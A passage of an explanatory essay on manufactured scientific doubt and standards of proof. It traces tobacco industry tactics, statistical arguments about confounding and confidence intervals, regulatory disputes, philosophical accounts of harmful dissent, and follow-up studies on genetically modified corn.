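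Later statisticians added the requirement that the hidden factor's effect on the disease be at least as strong as the link it is supposed to explain. Ding and VanderWeele (2015), in *Sensitivity Analysis Without Assumptions*, combined the two conditions. If the factor is *u* times as common among smokers and multiplies the risk of disease by *v*, the largest risk ratio it can produce on its own is *uv*/(*u* + *v* − 1). To explain a ratio of nine when *u* and *v* are equal, each must be about 17.5. *The impossible confounder*, a paper on COVID-19 vaccines, gives too weak a condition, requiring only that the product of the two reach the observed ratio. A factor with *u* and *v* both equal to 3 meets that condition for a ratio of nine, but by Ding and VanderWeele's formula it can explain a ratio of only 1.8.

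A strong association doesn't prove causation either. Zhang and Small describe a 1976 study, co-written by the chemist Linus Pauling, in which terminal cancer patients who took vitamin C lived about 210 days, compared with 50 for similar patients who didn't. The comparison misled Pauling because doctors had classified the vitamin C patients as terminal much earlier in their illness. Randomized trials found no benefit.

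The argument also works badly in reverse, as a reason to dismiss small ratios. The epidemiologist Jan Vandenbroucke, in a commentary quoted by Schield, complained that people had turned it into a rule that only ratios above about three are credible. A small ratio is easier to explain away, but the alternative explanation still needs evidence. Smoking causes heart disease, for example, even though the ratio is small.

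### Whether it took a campaign

Fisher's objection improved the assessment because the reply to it gave experts a way to measure how much a hidden cause could matter. The industry's campaign deserves much less credit. The studies that settled the matter were under way before the campaign began. Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill sent their questionnaire to British doctors in 1951, and Hammond and Daniel Horn began enrolling nearly 190,000 American men in early 1952. Fisher and Berkson were eminent enough to get a hearing without a public relations firm, and the scientists who wrote the reply worked for the government, the American Cancer Society and research institutes.

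The campaign made the objections famous, which may have made answering them more urgent. *Diagnosis* (2022) reproduces a 1959 press interview in which Clarence Little, the industry committee's scientific director, complains that Hammond and Horn ignored sex, personality and earlier infections. The interview cites Berkson in his support. But the industry treated objections much the same after they had been answered. It was still appealing to smokers' constitutions decades after Cornfield had shown that a hidden cause would have to be nine times as common among smokers to explain the evidence. Someone who wanted to learn the answer would have looked for such a factor or dropped the idea.

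The tobacco industry's campaign was a clear case of manufactured doubt, because most of the industry's own people didn't share the doubt it promoted. In 1958, three scientists from the British tobacco industry toured American companies and laboratories and reported that all but one of the people they had met thought smoking caused lung cancer, at least in a broad sense of "cause".

### A committee the industry could veto

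In June 1961 four American health organizations asked President Kennedy for a commission on smoking. A year later the surgeon general, Luther Terry, announced an expert committee instead. According to its *Introduction, Summaries, and Conclusions*, Terry met officials, medical organizations and the Tobacco Institute in July 1962, and they drew up a list of more than 150 scientists. Any organization at the meeting could strike any name without giving a reason. The group also removed anyone who had taken a public position on smoking, and Terry picked ten of the rest. The committee was to assess only the danger, and deciding what to do about it would come later.

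Donald Shopland, who worked on the staff of the Surgeon General's Advisory Committee on Smoking and Health as a teenager, told the Cancer History Project that the rule against public positions eliminated nearly everyone who had done any work on the subject. The committee made up for the lost expertise by consulting widely. In the acknowledgements of its *Report of the Advisory Committee to the Surgeon General*, it thanked Cornfield, Hammond and Doll, but also Berkson, Little and the major cigarette companies. According to PBS's *This surgeon general's famous report alerted Americans to the deadly dangers*, five of the ten members smoked.

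In its report of 11 January 1964, the Surgeon General's advisory committee concluded that cigarette smoking causes lung cancer in men and that its effect far outweighs all other factors. The evidence for women was more limited but pointed the same way. In *Two Surgeon General's reports on smoking and cancer*, Parascandola, Weed and Dasgupta (2006) found that the strength of the association, which Cornfield had stressed, was among the considerations that carried the most weight.

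The veto made the committee's conclusion more convincing without making it milder, because critics could not easily claim that the committee was rigged against the industry. If Hammond and Doll had written the report themselves, they would probably have reached the same conclusion sooner, but critics could have said that they were defending their own work.

The industry did, however, deprive the committee of evidence on whether nicotine is addictive. In the memo quoted above, Yeaman wrote that "nicotine is addictive". Brown & Williamson had access to nicotine research that its British parent company had commissioned, but did not give the results to the committee, which had invited all the major manufacturers to submit information. The committee called smoking a habit, not an addiction, and the surgeon general did not formally reverse this until 1988. The committee might have reached the same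 conclusion even with the research, because of the definitions of addiction then in use. Still, it was in much the same position as the pump regulator who doesn't know whether a report exists.

### Secondhand smoke and the reviews

The campaign could more easily cast doubt on the evidence about secondhand smoke. A nonsmoker who lives with a smoker has roughly 1.2 to 1.3 times the usual risk of lung cancer. By Ding and VanderWeele's formula, a hidden factor with *u* and *v* both equal to about 1.7 could produce a ratio of 1.2, and it is easy to think of factors that might be that strong. Individual studies can also miss such a small effect by chance, and selective publicity works best under those conditions in the models of Weatherall and colleagues.

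Some of the objections were good. Peter Lee, a statistician who consulted for the industry, argued that some people who say they have never smoked are former smokers. Smokers tend to marry smokers, so this error would make living with a smoker look more dangerous than it is. Allan Hackshaw and colleagues pooled 37 studies in 1997 and adjusted for this error, diet and other biases. Lee's objection made the estimate more trustworthy, but the adjustments only changed the excess risk of lung cancer from 24% to 26%.

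In 1998 Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero published an analysis of 106 review articles on the health effects of secondhand smoke. Thirty-nine concluded that it was not harmful, including 29 of the 31 reviews by authors with tobacco industry affiliations and 10 of the other 75.

After Barnes and Bero adjusted for each review's quality, topic, date and peer-review status, the odds of finding no harm were still 88.4 times as high for industry-affiliated reviews as for the others. Odds exaggerate the gap when most reviews in one group reach the same conclusion. The percentages differed by a factor of about seven, with 94% of affiliated reviews finding no harm, against 13% of the others. The odds estimate is also imprecise because so few affiliated reviews found harm, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 16 to 477.

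The companies may have hired people who already doubted the danger instead of changing anyone's mind, but this makes little difference to a reader of the literature. Someone counting reviews would have found 37% dissenting, or 13% after excluding those by industry affiliates.

### The campaign against the cancer agency's study

The International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization, began a large European study of secondhand smoke and lung cancer in 1988. In a 2000 paper in *The Lancet*, Elisa Ong and Stanton Glantz used internal documents to reconstruct the tobacco industry's response. Philip Morris led a plan to commission competing research, prepare journalists for the results and lobby governments against new smoking restrictions. The company planned to spend about $2 million in a single year, and up to $4 million more on research, while the IARC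 study cost about $2 million over ten years.

The study compared 650 lung cancer patients who had never smoked with 1,542 other people. Those who had lived with a smoker had 1.16 times the odds of lung cancer, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.93 to 1.44. The estimate was close to earlier ones, but because the interval includes 1, the study could not rule out chance on its own. In March 1998, months before the full paper appeared, a British newspaper announced that passive smoking did not cause cancer. The result was in fact weak evidence of harm, and it made sense to combine it with the other estimates. An IARC working group did that in 2002 and concluded that passive smoking causes lung cancer.

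*Environmental tobacco smoke* (1995), another study of leaked papers, found that Brown & Williamson and British American Tobacco had also done their own private research on secondhand smoke. In a related campaign for "sound science", the industry tried to change how much evidence regulators require.

### Experts, official findings and the public

The industry did little to change what experts thought about whether smoking causes lung cancer. Within about three years of the Frank Statement, a study group of American health agencies and charities concluded that heavy smoking was a cause of the disease. Even scientists who received the industry's grants seem not to have been persuaded by its position. In 1991 Michael Cummings and colleagues published a survey of scientists funded by the industry's research committee, by then called the Council for Tobacco Research. Nearly all who replied believed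 that smoking causes serious and often fatal diseases.

It is harder to tell how long the industry delayed official findings. Surgeon General Leroy Burney said in 1957 that the evidence increasingly pointed to excessive smoking as a cause of lung cancer, and in 1959 that smoking was the main factor in the disease's rise. The comprehensive official report came in 1964. If the industry caused the whole delay after Burney's first statement, it gained six and a half years, but researchers spent some of that time collecting better evidence. Britain's Royal College of Physicians, which began a review in 1959, didn't report until 1962. The industry probably delayed official findings on lung cancer by a few years at most, and findings on addiction by considerably more.

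Any delay mattered because people acted on the report. According to *Clearing the Air* (LeMaistre, Shopland and Farber, 2024), cigarette consumption fell by 15% in the three months after the report appeared, but by only 5% over the whole year. Consumption per adult never returned to its 1963 level of 4,345 cigarettes.

Public belief moved more slowly than expert opinion. In Gallup polls, about four in ten Americans said in 1954 that smoking was a cause of lung cancer, and about seven in ten did in 1969. Roughly three in ten were still unpersuaded five years after the surgeon general's report, in the year of the memo about doubt. Not all of this doubt can be attributed to the industry's campaign, since smokers had their own reasons not to believe bad news, but the industry had aimed at public opinion and had the most room to succeed there. Despite this doubt, companies facing lawsuits from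 sick smokers later began to argue that everyone had always known cigarettes were dangerous, according to the historian Robert Proctor, quoted in Medical Xpress' *Tobacco companies obstructed science, history professor says* (2007).

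## Disputes over how much proof is enough

The cigarette companies disputed individual studies of secondhand smoke and also tried to change how strong the evidence had to be before regulators accepted it. A movement that succeeds at this can reverse an official finding without producing a new study or identifying a flaw in an old one. Such arguments are hard to judge because the right standard of proof depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be.

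### The costs of false alarms and misses

Suppose a regulator must decide whether to accept that a solvent causes cancer. Let *p* be the probability that it does, *F* the cost of accepting a danger that isn't real (a false alarm) and *M* the cost of rejecting one that is (a miss). If she accepts the danger, she is wrong with probability 1 − *p*, so the expected cost is (1 − *p*)*F*. If she rejects it, the expected cost is *pM*. Accepting is cheaper when *pM* is greater than (1 − *p*)*F*, which is the same as:

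*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

Now suppose the evidence puts *p* at 40%. The manufacturer thinks a false alarm would cost 30 million dollars in new equipment and a miss 10 million in medical care. The threshold is then 75%, so the regulator should reject the claim of danger. People living near the factory think a false alarm would cost 10 million and a miss 90 million. That lowers the threshold to 10%, so she should accept the claim. The manufacturer and the neighbours can therefore want opposite findings even if they agree completely about the evidence.

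In 1953 the philosopher Richard Rudner concluded from similar reasoning that scientists can't avoid value judgments, because evidence never makes a hypothesis certain and someone has to decide when it is strong enough. Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists need only report the probability and let others decide. *A (Consequence-Oriented) critique of the argument from inductive risk* adds that individual scientists should not be responsible for working out all the social consequences of a mistake. Assessors and regulators may also count the same caution twice. If an assessor rounds a 40% probability up to "causes cancer" because a miss would be terrible, the regulator may take the danger as nearly certain and then add her own safety margin.

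Jeffrey's advice keeps the estimate separate from the decision, but agencies often blur the two. When the EPA set an ozone standard in 1979, it published fifteen pages of scientific justification. Its administrator, Douglas Costle, later conceded that the choice of standard "was a value judgment".

### A rule that secondhand smoke could not pass

In the 1990s Philip Morris promoted "Good Epidemiology Practices", its modified version of standards that a chemical industry association had first proposed. UCSF's *Internal documents reveal tobacco industry strategy to undermine unwelcome research* (2001), a summary of a study by Ong and Glantz, links the company to apparently independent seminars on these standards in the United States, Britain, the European Union and China. The company also hired public relations firms to help set up a "sound science" coalition that looked like a grassroots group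 of scientists and policymakers.

One proposal was to reject evidence unless it showed a relative risk greater than two, meaning exposed people got the disease more than twice as often as unexposed people. According to *The Science for Profit Model*, the relative risks for secondhand smoke are about 1.2 for lung cancer and 1.3 for heart disease.

Cornfield's argument is a reasonable ground for caution about small relative risks, and a relative risk of two also matters in some lawsuits. Above two, the exposure causes more than half of the cases among exposed people, so a patient can argue that it more likely than not caused his own illness. But that is a rule for compensating one patient, and it works badly as a test of whether a danger exists. Suppose heart disease would normally kill 2,000 of a million exposed people each year. A relative risk of 1.3 would mean 600 extra deaths, yet it falls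 below the threshold. If a rare disease would normally kill two of them, a relative risk of three would exceed the threshold with only four extra deaths.

Better evidence could not have satisfied the rule either, because a larger study of secondhand smoke would only have shown more precisely that the ratio was about 1.2. The effort failed to persuade its main target, the International Agency for Research on Cancer, which accepted in 2002 that secondhand smoke was dangerous.

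### The EPA's 90% confidence interval

In a December 1992 report, the EPA classified secondhand smoke as a known human carcinogen. The agency pooled 11 American studies of women who had never smoked and estimated that living with a smoker raised their risk of lung cancer by 19%, with a 90% confidence interval of 4% to 35%.

Schachtman Law's *EPA Post Hoc Statistical Tests*, a lawyer's blog post critical of the agency, describes the main statistical complaint, which is that the EPA switched from a 95% confidence interval to a 90% one when assessing secondhand smoke. The narrower interval was less likely to include 1, the value for no effect, but it raised the chance of error at each end from 2.5% to 5%. The EPA argued that scientists already knew smoking caused lung cancer, so it needed to test only whether secondhand smoke was harmful, not whether it was protective.

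The table compares three standards, assuming data as precise as the EPA's.

| Standard for accepting the danger | Chance of flagging a harmless exposure | Chance of detecting a true ratio of 1.19 |
|---|---|---|
| 95% interval lies above 1 | 2.5% | 59% |
| 90% interval lies above 1 | 5% | 71% |
| Estimated ratio is above 2 | Almost zero | Almost zero |

If the EPA assessed 100 harmful exposures of this kind and 100 harmless ones, it would detect about 12 more of the harmful ones under the 90% standard, but it would also raise two or three more false alarms. That is worthwhile unless a false alarm does more than four times as much harm as a miss.

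Critics still had a fair point about timing, because an agency that chooses its standard after seeing the results can often get the answer it wants. But the choice probably didn't matter here, since the EPA's published figures imply a 95% interval from about 1.02 to 1.39, which also excludes 1. The critics' other charge, that the EPA had picked favourable studies, was potentially more serious because the choice of studies can change the estimate itself.

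According to Bero in *Tobacco industry manipulation of research*, the industry's objections also improved the EPA's report, because the agency revised it in response to valid criticisms. She adds that the volume of industry comments probably delayed the report. Philip Morris called its own strategy "sand in the gears", and the final version appeared about two and a half years after the first draft.

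Tobacco growers and manufacturers sued the EPA, and in July 1998 a federal district court in North Carolina ruled for them. According to Environmental Law Reporter's *Flue-Cured Tobacco Coop. Stabilization Corp. v. EPA* (1998), the court held that the EPA had the authority to assess secondhand smoke but had violated the indoor air research law under which it acted. The judge also agreed with many of the statistical objections. An appeals court reversed the ruling in 2002 without deciding the statistical dispute, because the EPA's report was not a "final agency action" that courts could review. California's environmental agency had meanwhile done its own, broader assessment. Bero notes that this assessment addressed the industry's criticisms of the EPA, and that its reviewers still concluded in 1997 that secondhand smoke had a major effect on public health.

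### From the Data Quality Act to "gold standard science"

Philip Morris also tried to write its preferred standards into law. *Legislating "sound science"* (Baba, Cook and colleagues, 2005) found that the company worked with others in the late 1990s to draft language for laws on data access and data quality. The Data Access Act of 1998 opened the raw data from federally funded research to the public. The Data Quality Act, which Congress passed in December 2000, led to standards for the information that federal agencies publish and let outsiders request corrections.

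Open data is a good principle, and it helped critics find real errors in climate research. But UCSF's *Unprecedented industry-backed laws limit public safety, study shows* (2005) explains that the laws did not apply to industry-funded research. If government and company studies contain the same number of errors, outsiders will find more of them in the government's studies, and its research will look worse than it is.

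The Data Quality Act proved weaker in court than its critics feared. In 2006 a federal appeals court held that it gave outsiders no enforceable right to have information corrected. In January 2021 the EPA adopted a related rule that gave less weight to some studies whose underlying data were not public. The rule could have applied to air pollution studies that rely on confidential medical records. A court threw it out within a month, at the new administration's request.

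President Trump returned to the subject on 23 May 2025 with Executive Order 14303, "Restoring Gold Standard Science". He told agencies to use science that is reproducible, testable, open about its uncertainty, free of conflicts of interest and subject to unbiased peer review. He also told them to avoid relying on highly unlikely and overly precautionary scenarios unless the law required them or they were otherwise relevant.

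Few scientists would object to most of that list as ideals. But some good evidence can't meet every item. Researchers can't repeat the Chernobyl accident to check a result, for example. Much therefore depends on who decides when a study falls short, and under the order, a political appointee at each agency oversees those decisions.

Officials have applied these ideals unevenly. Two months after the order, the Energy Department published its Climate Working Group's report without outside peer review. On 19 November 2025, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) changed its web page on vaccines and autism to say that the statement that vaccines do not cause autism is "not an evidence-based claim", because studies had not ruled out that infant vaccines cause it. The health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., had campaigned against vaccines for years. The CDC cited the Data Quality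 Act as the reason for the change. A cigarette company had promoted that law to make dangers harder to establish, and the CDC was now using it in a way that made safety harder to establish.

### Demanding proof of safety

The CDC's new standard, like the rule about relative risks, is impossible to satisfy. In 2019 Anders Hviid and colleagues reported that, among 657,461 Danish children, those who had received the measles-mumps-rubella vaccine had 0.93 times the autism rate of the others (95% confidence interval 0.85 to 1.02). This is strong evidence against any increase larger than about 2%, but it does not rule out an increase of 1%. If a vaccine has no effect, the interval will almost always include some small increase, however many children researchers study.

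Risk-raising movements more often ask for proof of safety by appealing to the precautionary principle, which has weaker and stronger forms. In the 1992 Rio Declaration, governments agreed that a lack of full scientific certainty was no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious environmental damage. This fits the threshold rule, since a regulator who expects a missed hazard to do great harm should act on a probability of 10% or even less. The World Charter for Nature, which the United Nations General Assembly adopted in 1982, went further, stating that where possible harms are not fully understood, "the activities should not proceed". In 1998 a group of scientists and environmental advocates issued the Wingspread Statement, which placed the burden of proof on whoever proposes an activity.

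Putting the burden of proof on the proposer is often sensible. Companies usually know more about their products than anyone else does, and Shin's model supports placing the burden on the better-informed party. Regulators already require drug companies to test their products before selling them. But such a requirement needs a stated limit, because no number of people is enough to show that a risk is zero. If none of *n* people suffers a particular harm, researchers can be 95% confident that it affects fewer than about 3 in *n*. Showing that a harm is rarer than one in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 people without a case, and showing that it is rarer than one in a million takes about three million. Researchers need many more people if the harm also has other causes, as autism does.

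The strongest versions of the precautionary principle set the threshold of proof close to zero, which makes sense only if false alarms do almost no harm compared with misses. But false alarms often do considerable harm, as when a country rejects a reactor and burns more coal, which kills far more people per unit of electricity than nuclear power does. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has objected that the strong principle, applied consistently, forbids both building the reactor and not building it. In practice, people avoid this contradiction by applying the principle only to the risks they have noticed.

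### Which dissent harms knowledge

Philosophers have tried to identify the point at which a dispute of this kind damages knowledge. Biddle and Leuschner (2015), in *Climate Skepticism and the Manufacture of Doubt*, wanted a test that did not depend on guessing anyone's motives. In their view, dissent from a hypothesis is harmful if all four of these conditions hold:

- Wrongly rejecting the hypothesis would probably have severe consequences.
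- The dissenting research violates established standards.
- The research avoids risks to producers at the expense of the public.
- Those risks fall largely on different people.

Bisphenol A, an oestrogen-like chemical used in plastics, illustrates the idea. Some industry-funded studies used a strain of rat that is unusually insensitive to oestrogen, although toxicologists had agreed that researchers should choose animals that respond to such chemicals. In one survey of low-dose studies, 90% of the government-funded studies and none of the industry-funded ones found a link to harm.

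Their main climate example is less convincing. They treat McIntyre and McKitrick's work on the hockey stick as biased because it discarded a real pattern as noise. But the National Research Council's committee also advised against the centring method the two had criticized. A paper can break one standard and still be right that another paper broke a different one. Industry research can also meet the usual standards and still mislead. Bero reports no consistent link between industry sponsorship and poor study methods.

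The best-known objections come from de Melo-Martín and Intemann, in *The Fight Against Doubt* (2018). They point out that people who claim that vaccines are unsafe, or that HIV does not cause AIDS, work against the interests of drug companies, so the conditions about producers exclude two of the clearest cases of harmful dissent. They also note that opponents often disagree about whether anyone has broken a standard. A simpler test based on money fails too. Furman's review, also titled *The Fight against Doubt*, cites the book's example of Paul Offit, a prominent defender of vaccines who has investments in the vaccine industry.

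Miller acknowledges in *When is Scientific Dissent Epistemically Inappropriate?* that Biddle and Leuschner have a partial defence. They claimed only that dissent meeting all four conditions is harmful, not that all harmful dissent meets them. Paetkau (2024), in *Inductive risk and epistemically detrimental dissent in policy-relevant science*, would judge each condition by degree and not require all four. That approach could cover the vaccine case, but people would then have to agree on how much weight to give each condition.

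Soazig Le Bihan and Iheanyi Amadi proposed a rival account of detrimental dissent in *On epistemically detrimental dissent* (2017). They argue that dissent does harm when someone produces skewed science and spreads it effectively to the public. In their view, hidden agendas and severe consequences can contribute to the harm but are neither necessary nor sufficient for it.

De Melo-Martín and Intemann doubt that any such test will work and recommend addressing public distrust of science instead. Their main example is South Africa, where President Thabo Mbeki suspected mainstream AIDS researchers of racism and turned to dissenters, and about 330,000 preventable deaths followed.

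The table shows how these ideas apply to the tobacco industry's campaign on secondhand smoke, which lowered the estimate of risk, and to the claim that vaccines cause autism, which raised it. A 1998 paper by the British doctor Andrew Wakefield made the autism claim famous, and *The Lancet* retracted the paper in 2010.

| Account | Campaign on secondhand smoke | Claim about vaccines and autism |
|---|---|---|
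| Biddle and Leuschner: four conditions | Harmful | Not covered, because the claim hurts producers |
| Le Bihan and Amadi: skewed science, widely spread | Harmful, because of the skewed reviews | Harmful |
| de Melo-Martín and Intemann: distrust is the root problem | Poor fit | Good fit |

Distrust does not explain the tobacco campaign well, because the companies relied on the public's trust in scientists. Le Bihan and Amadi's account is right about both cases, but it does not clearly cover the rule about relative risks, which required no skewed research because Philip Morris could apply it to other people's honest studies. Their account also does not clearly cover the propagandist in Weatherall and colleagues' model, who likewise uses only honest results.

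Miller's condition fits these cases better. He would reject any standard of evidence that makes a particular result very unlikely from the start. One of his examples is an industry researcher who fed ladybirds modified corn and found that almost all were dead after eight days. In the next experiment, the researcher stopped recording after seven days and declared the corn safe. The rule about relative risks fails Miller's test because applying it would almost never reveal a small but real danger. The demand that studies rule out every link to autism also fails, because no vaccine could meet it. The EPA's 90% interval passes because either finding was possible. Miller's two other conditions, fairness and political legitimacy, are less useful for judging knowledge because an unfair campaign can still make a correct objection.

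Scholars disagree about how to respond to dissent once it has been identified as harmful. In *Who's Afraid of Dissent?* (2014), de Melo-Martín and Intemann called targeting it "both misguided and dangerous". Leuschner replied in 2018 that it was reasonable to worry about wrongly disqualifying dissenters, but that someone still has to expose manufactured dissent to protect scientific and public debate. Nash, in *In defense of “targeting” some dissent about science*, adds that leaving such dissent alone can also be dangerous.

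Leuschner's remedy is milder than silencing people, and the reviews of secondhand smoke show its value, because readers could judge them much better once they knew which authors had industry ties. But the practice can also go wrong. In *Warning*, Phillips (2007) complained that anti-tobacco activists were attacking legitimate scientists. His research had funding from a smokeless tobacco company, which is worth knowing but does not answer the complaint.

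Some cases will remain hard to classify under any of these tests. In *Navigating Dissent by Managing Value Judgments*, Elliott gives the example of bisphenol A, where people still disagree about whether its defenders' objections are legitimate. He suggests making the value judgments in such disputes explicit. In the solvent example, the regulator could publish the 40% probability together with the costs that the manufacturer and the neighbours each assumed.

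## Forcing new studies: genetically modified crops

Opponents of genetically modified crops have several times pushed governments and companies into collecting more evidence when people disagreed about whether the existing evidence was strong enough. The value of the new research varied widely. In one case, research costing about 200,000 dollars produced a much better estimate of a risk to butterflies. In another, European governments spent more than seven million euros checking a weak study of rats, and the official risk estimate did not change.

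### Monarch butterflies and corn pollen

In 1995 the EPA began approving Bt corn, which carries a gene from the bacterium *Bacillus thuringiensis*. The corn makes a protein that kills the European corn borer, a moth whose caterpillars tunnel into the stalks. The protein also kills many other caterpillars. According to *Three Years Later*, the Pew Initiative on Food and Biotechnology's history of the episode, the EPA assumed that Bt corn could harm monarch butterflies but thought they would seldom be in cornfields, so it did not require tests on them. Based on the companies' figures, it also expected Bt corn to make up about 5% of the crop by 2000.

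Monarch caterpillars eat only milkweed, which grows in and around cornfields, and corn pollen blows onto its leaves. John Losey, an entomologist at Cornell University, dusted milkweed leaves with pollen from Bt corn in his laboratory and put caterpillars on them. In May 1999 he and two colleagues reported in *Nature* that 44% of the caterpillars died within four days, while none died on leaves with ordinary corn pollen. The caterpillars had nothing else to eat, and Losey had judged the amount of pollen by eye.

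Greenpeace demonstrators dressed as monarch butterflies collapsed in front of the US Capitol, and the Union of Concerned Scientists sent out press releases for days. Neither group had discovered the problem. Losey had a government research grant, and *Field deposition of Bt transgenic corn pollen* (Hansen Jesse and Obrycki, 2000) described a separate experiment, already under way, with pollen that had fallen naturally in a cornfield. Within 48 hours, 20% of caterpillars on leaves with this pollen died, compared with 3% on leaves without pollen. The campaigners added urgency. Margaret Mellon of the Union of Concerned Scientists told the Pew Initiative on Food and Biotechnology that "without media attention we knew nothing would be done".

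The first attempt to determine whether Bt corn harmed monarch butterflies failed. In November 1999, researchers presented new results at a meeting organized by the seed companies, which had paid for about 60% of the work. Before the scientists had finished, a trade association issued a press release saying that they were likely to conclude that Bt corn was no hazard to monarchs. Some of the scientists disagreed with that conclusion when a reporter asked them about it.

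A month later the EPA told the companies that they would have to supply data on monarchs to keep selling the corn. The Department of Agriculture's Agricultural Research Service and an industry group then contributed $100,000 each. According to the service's *Q&A*, the five people who chose the projects included Mellon and a scientist from Monsanto, the largest seller of modified seed. This was close to an adversarial collaboration, a study that opponents design together after agreeing on which results would support each side.

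### From toxicity to risk

Losey had measured only toxicity, but estimating risk means multiplying toxicity by exposure. Sears, Hellmich and colleagues (2001) combined the two in *Impact of Bt corn pollen on monarch butterfly populations*, using field data from several states and Canada. They needed to know how many caterpillars live near corn, how many of those are feeding while the pollen falls, how much of the corn is Bt corn, and how many of the exposed caterpillars swallow a harmful dose.

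Suppose that half of all monarch caterpillars live in cornfields and that 40% of those feed while the corn is shedding pollen. Out of a million caterpillars, 200,000 would then be exposed if all the corn were Bt corn. Sears and colleagues put Bt corn's share at 19%, which lowers the number exposed to 38,000. If 1% of these die, that is 380 deaths per million caterpillars.

The table repeats the calculation for Event 176, the one type of Bt corn that did prove harmful. (The market shares in the first two rows are real, and the rest is illustrative.)

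| Type of Bt corn | Share of all corn | Deaths among exposed caterpillars | Deaths per million caterpillars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common types | 19% | 1% | 380 |
| Event 176 at its peak | 2% | 50% | 2,000 |
| Event 176 if it had become popular | 19% | 50% | 19,000 |

Pollen from the common types of genetically modified corn had no toxic effect on caterpillars below about 1,000 grains per square centimetre of leaf, and leaves inside cornfields carried about 170 on average. A US government summary, International Information Programs (2001), put the deaths at no more than 500 per million caterpillars.

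Event 176 pollen did some harm at only 10 grains per square centimetre. Wolt, Peterson and colleagues (2003), in *A Screening Level Approach for Nontarget Insect Risk Assessment*, divided the average amount of pollen on leaves by the amount that kills half of newly hatched caterpillars. Inside a field of Event 176 the result was between 0.44 and 1.05, depending on which toxicity test they used. At the upper figure, an average leaf carried enough pollen to kill half the newly hatched caterpillars feeding on it. (Two of the four authors worked for a seed company.)

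Event 176 never became popular because it made too little toxin in the stalk, where the corn borers are. Its maker had already decided to withdraw it, and its registration expired in 2001. Karen Oberhauser, a monarch specialist on the research team, thought it was only luck that farmers hadn't planted more of it.

The EPA's original assessment had been roughly right about the common types of Bt corn, but partly for the wrong reasons. Many monarchs turned out to lay their eggs inside cornfields, and by 2000 Bt corn made up about 25% of the US crop, five times the forecast. The butterflies were safe mainly because the pollen of the common types contained so little toxin. In October 2001 the EPA renewed the registrations of the remaining types for five years.

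Four scientists, including Losey and Oberhauser, had asked for a one-year renewal because the studies had left out anthers, the parts of the flower that produce pollen, which contain more of the toxin than the pollen itself. The EPA asked the companies to study longer exposure because most of the experiments covered only the early stages of the caterpillars' lives. Dively, Rose and colleagues (2004) exposed caterpillars for as long as the pollen fell and found that 23.7% fewer reached adulthood. Across the Corn Belt, this came to 0.6% additional deaths. That is about twelve times the 2001 ceiling, though the two calculations are not strictly comparable. The increase is still small, since more than 90% of the caterpillars die anyway.

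Weedkiller may have been the bigger threat. Many farmers also planted crops that tolerate the herbicide glyphosate, which let them kill the milkweed in their fields. In 2012 Oberhauser and John Pleasants, another member of the monarch team, estimated that the Midwest had lost 58% of its milkweed between 1999 and 2010. Researchers still dispute how much this contributed to the monarch's decline, but the campaign had directed attention to pollen, which was probably the lesser danger.

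The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), which assesses modified crops for the EU, has not entirely ruled out harm to butterflies from Bt corn pollen. It recommends keeping one type of Bt corn 20 metres from protected habitats in case an untested butterfly species is extremely sensitive. Its *Assessment of the 2023 post‐market environmental monitoring report* calls that risk hypothetical because nobody has found such a species.

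### Séralini's rats

In September 2012 Gilles-Éric Séralini, a molecular biologist at the University of Caen in France, reported that rats developed more tumours and died earlier if they ate NK603, a Monsanto corn that tolerates the glyphosate herbicide Roundup, or drank water containing Roundup. According to *Advocacy Science*, Séralini chaired the scientific board of CRIIGEN, a campaigning research group. A book and a film accompanied his paper. According to *A Closer Look at GE Corn Findings* (Nicole, 2012), journalists who wanted early access to the paper had to agree not to consult other scientists, so the first news stories could not include independent criticism.

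His team had studied 200 rats for two years, in ten groups of ten males and ten females each. Three groups ate modified corn, three ate modified corn sprayed with Roundup, three drank Roundup in their water, and one served as the control. The rats were Sprague-Dawleys, a strain that often develops tumours in old age whatever it eats.

When tumours are naturally common, a small group of rats can easily have a high tumour rate by chance. Suppose that half of all females of this strain get tumours within two years, and that the corn and the herbicide have no effect on tumours. In a group of ten, eight or more rats will have tumours about 5.5% of the time. With nine treated groups, there is a 40% chance that this will happen in at least one. With 50 rats in each group, the usual number in a cancer study, the chance that any of the nine groups would have a tumour rate of 80% or more is only about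 1 in 10,000.

In *Republished study*, Séralini, Clair and colleagues (2014) replied that Monsanto had used the same strain in the 90-day trial it submitted for approval, and had analysed blood from the same number of rats per group. They also said they had not designed a cancer study. Small groups can miss a real harm as easily as they can suggest a false one, so the comparison is a reasonable criticism of Monsanto's trial, but it does not make their own tumour counts more reliable.

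EFSA concluded that the study's methods could not support its conclusions. The journal retracted the paper in November 2013 because the results were inconclusive, though the journal's editor had found no sign of fraud. Another journal republished it in June 2014. Internal documents released in 2017 show a Monsanto employee taking credit for getting outside experts to send critical letters to the first journal. The criticisms were sound, but readers should have known who had encouraged them.

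### What the follow-up trials found

Three publicly funded projects then reported on the same questions. Mampuys (2020) describes their designs in *The Deadlock in European GM Crop Authorisations as a Wicked Problem*, and EFSA gives the costs of the two later projects.

| Project | Corn tested | Length of trials | Cost | Harm found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRACE (EU) | MON810, a Bt corn | 90 days and one year | Almost €8 million | None |
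| G-TwYST (EU) | NK603 | 90 days and two years | €3.8 million | None |
| GMO90+ (France) | MON810 and NK603 | Six months | €3.7 million | None |

GRACE began in June 2012, three months before Séralini's paper appeared, although it is usually counted as a response to him. Its other work included reviewing the existing evidence on modified crops.

G-TwYST was the closest to a direct check. Steinberg, van der Voet and colleagues (2019) report in *Lack of adverse effects in subchronic and chronic toxicity/carcinogenicity studies* that rats ate diets containing up to 33% NK603 for two years without ill effects. They used a different strain, Wistar rats, which critics of GRACE had already called too resistant to tumours. Any extra tumours caused by the corn would be easier to see in a less tumour-prone strain, but a study using such a strain could miss a harm that affects only vulnerable animals.

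The trial settled the matter for some opponents but not others. The German campaign group Testbiotech accepted the result in the title of its analysis, *Feeding study with genetically engineered maize NK603 does not provide evidence of adverse effects on the health of rats*, though it complained that critical groups had too small a role in the project. The British campaign site GMWatch insisted that the European trials did not refute Séralini, and he still stands by his results.

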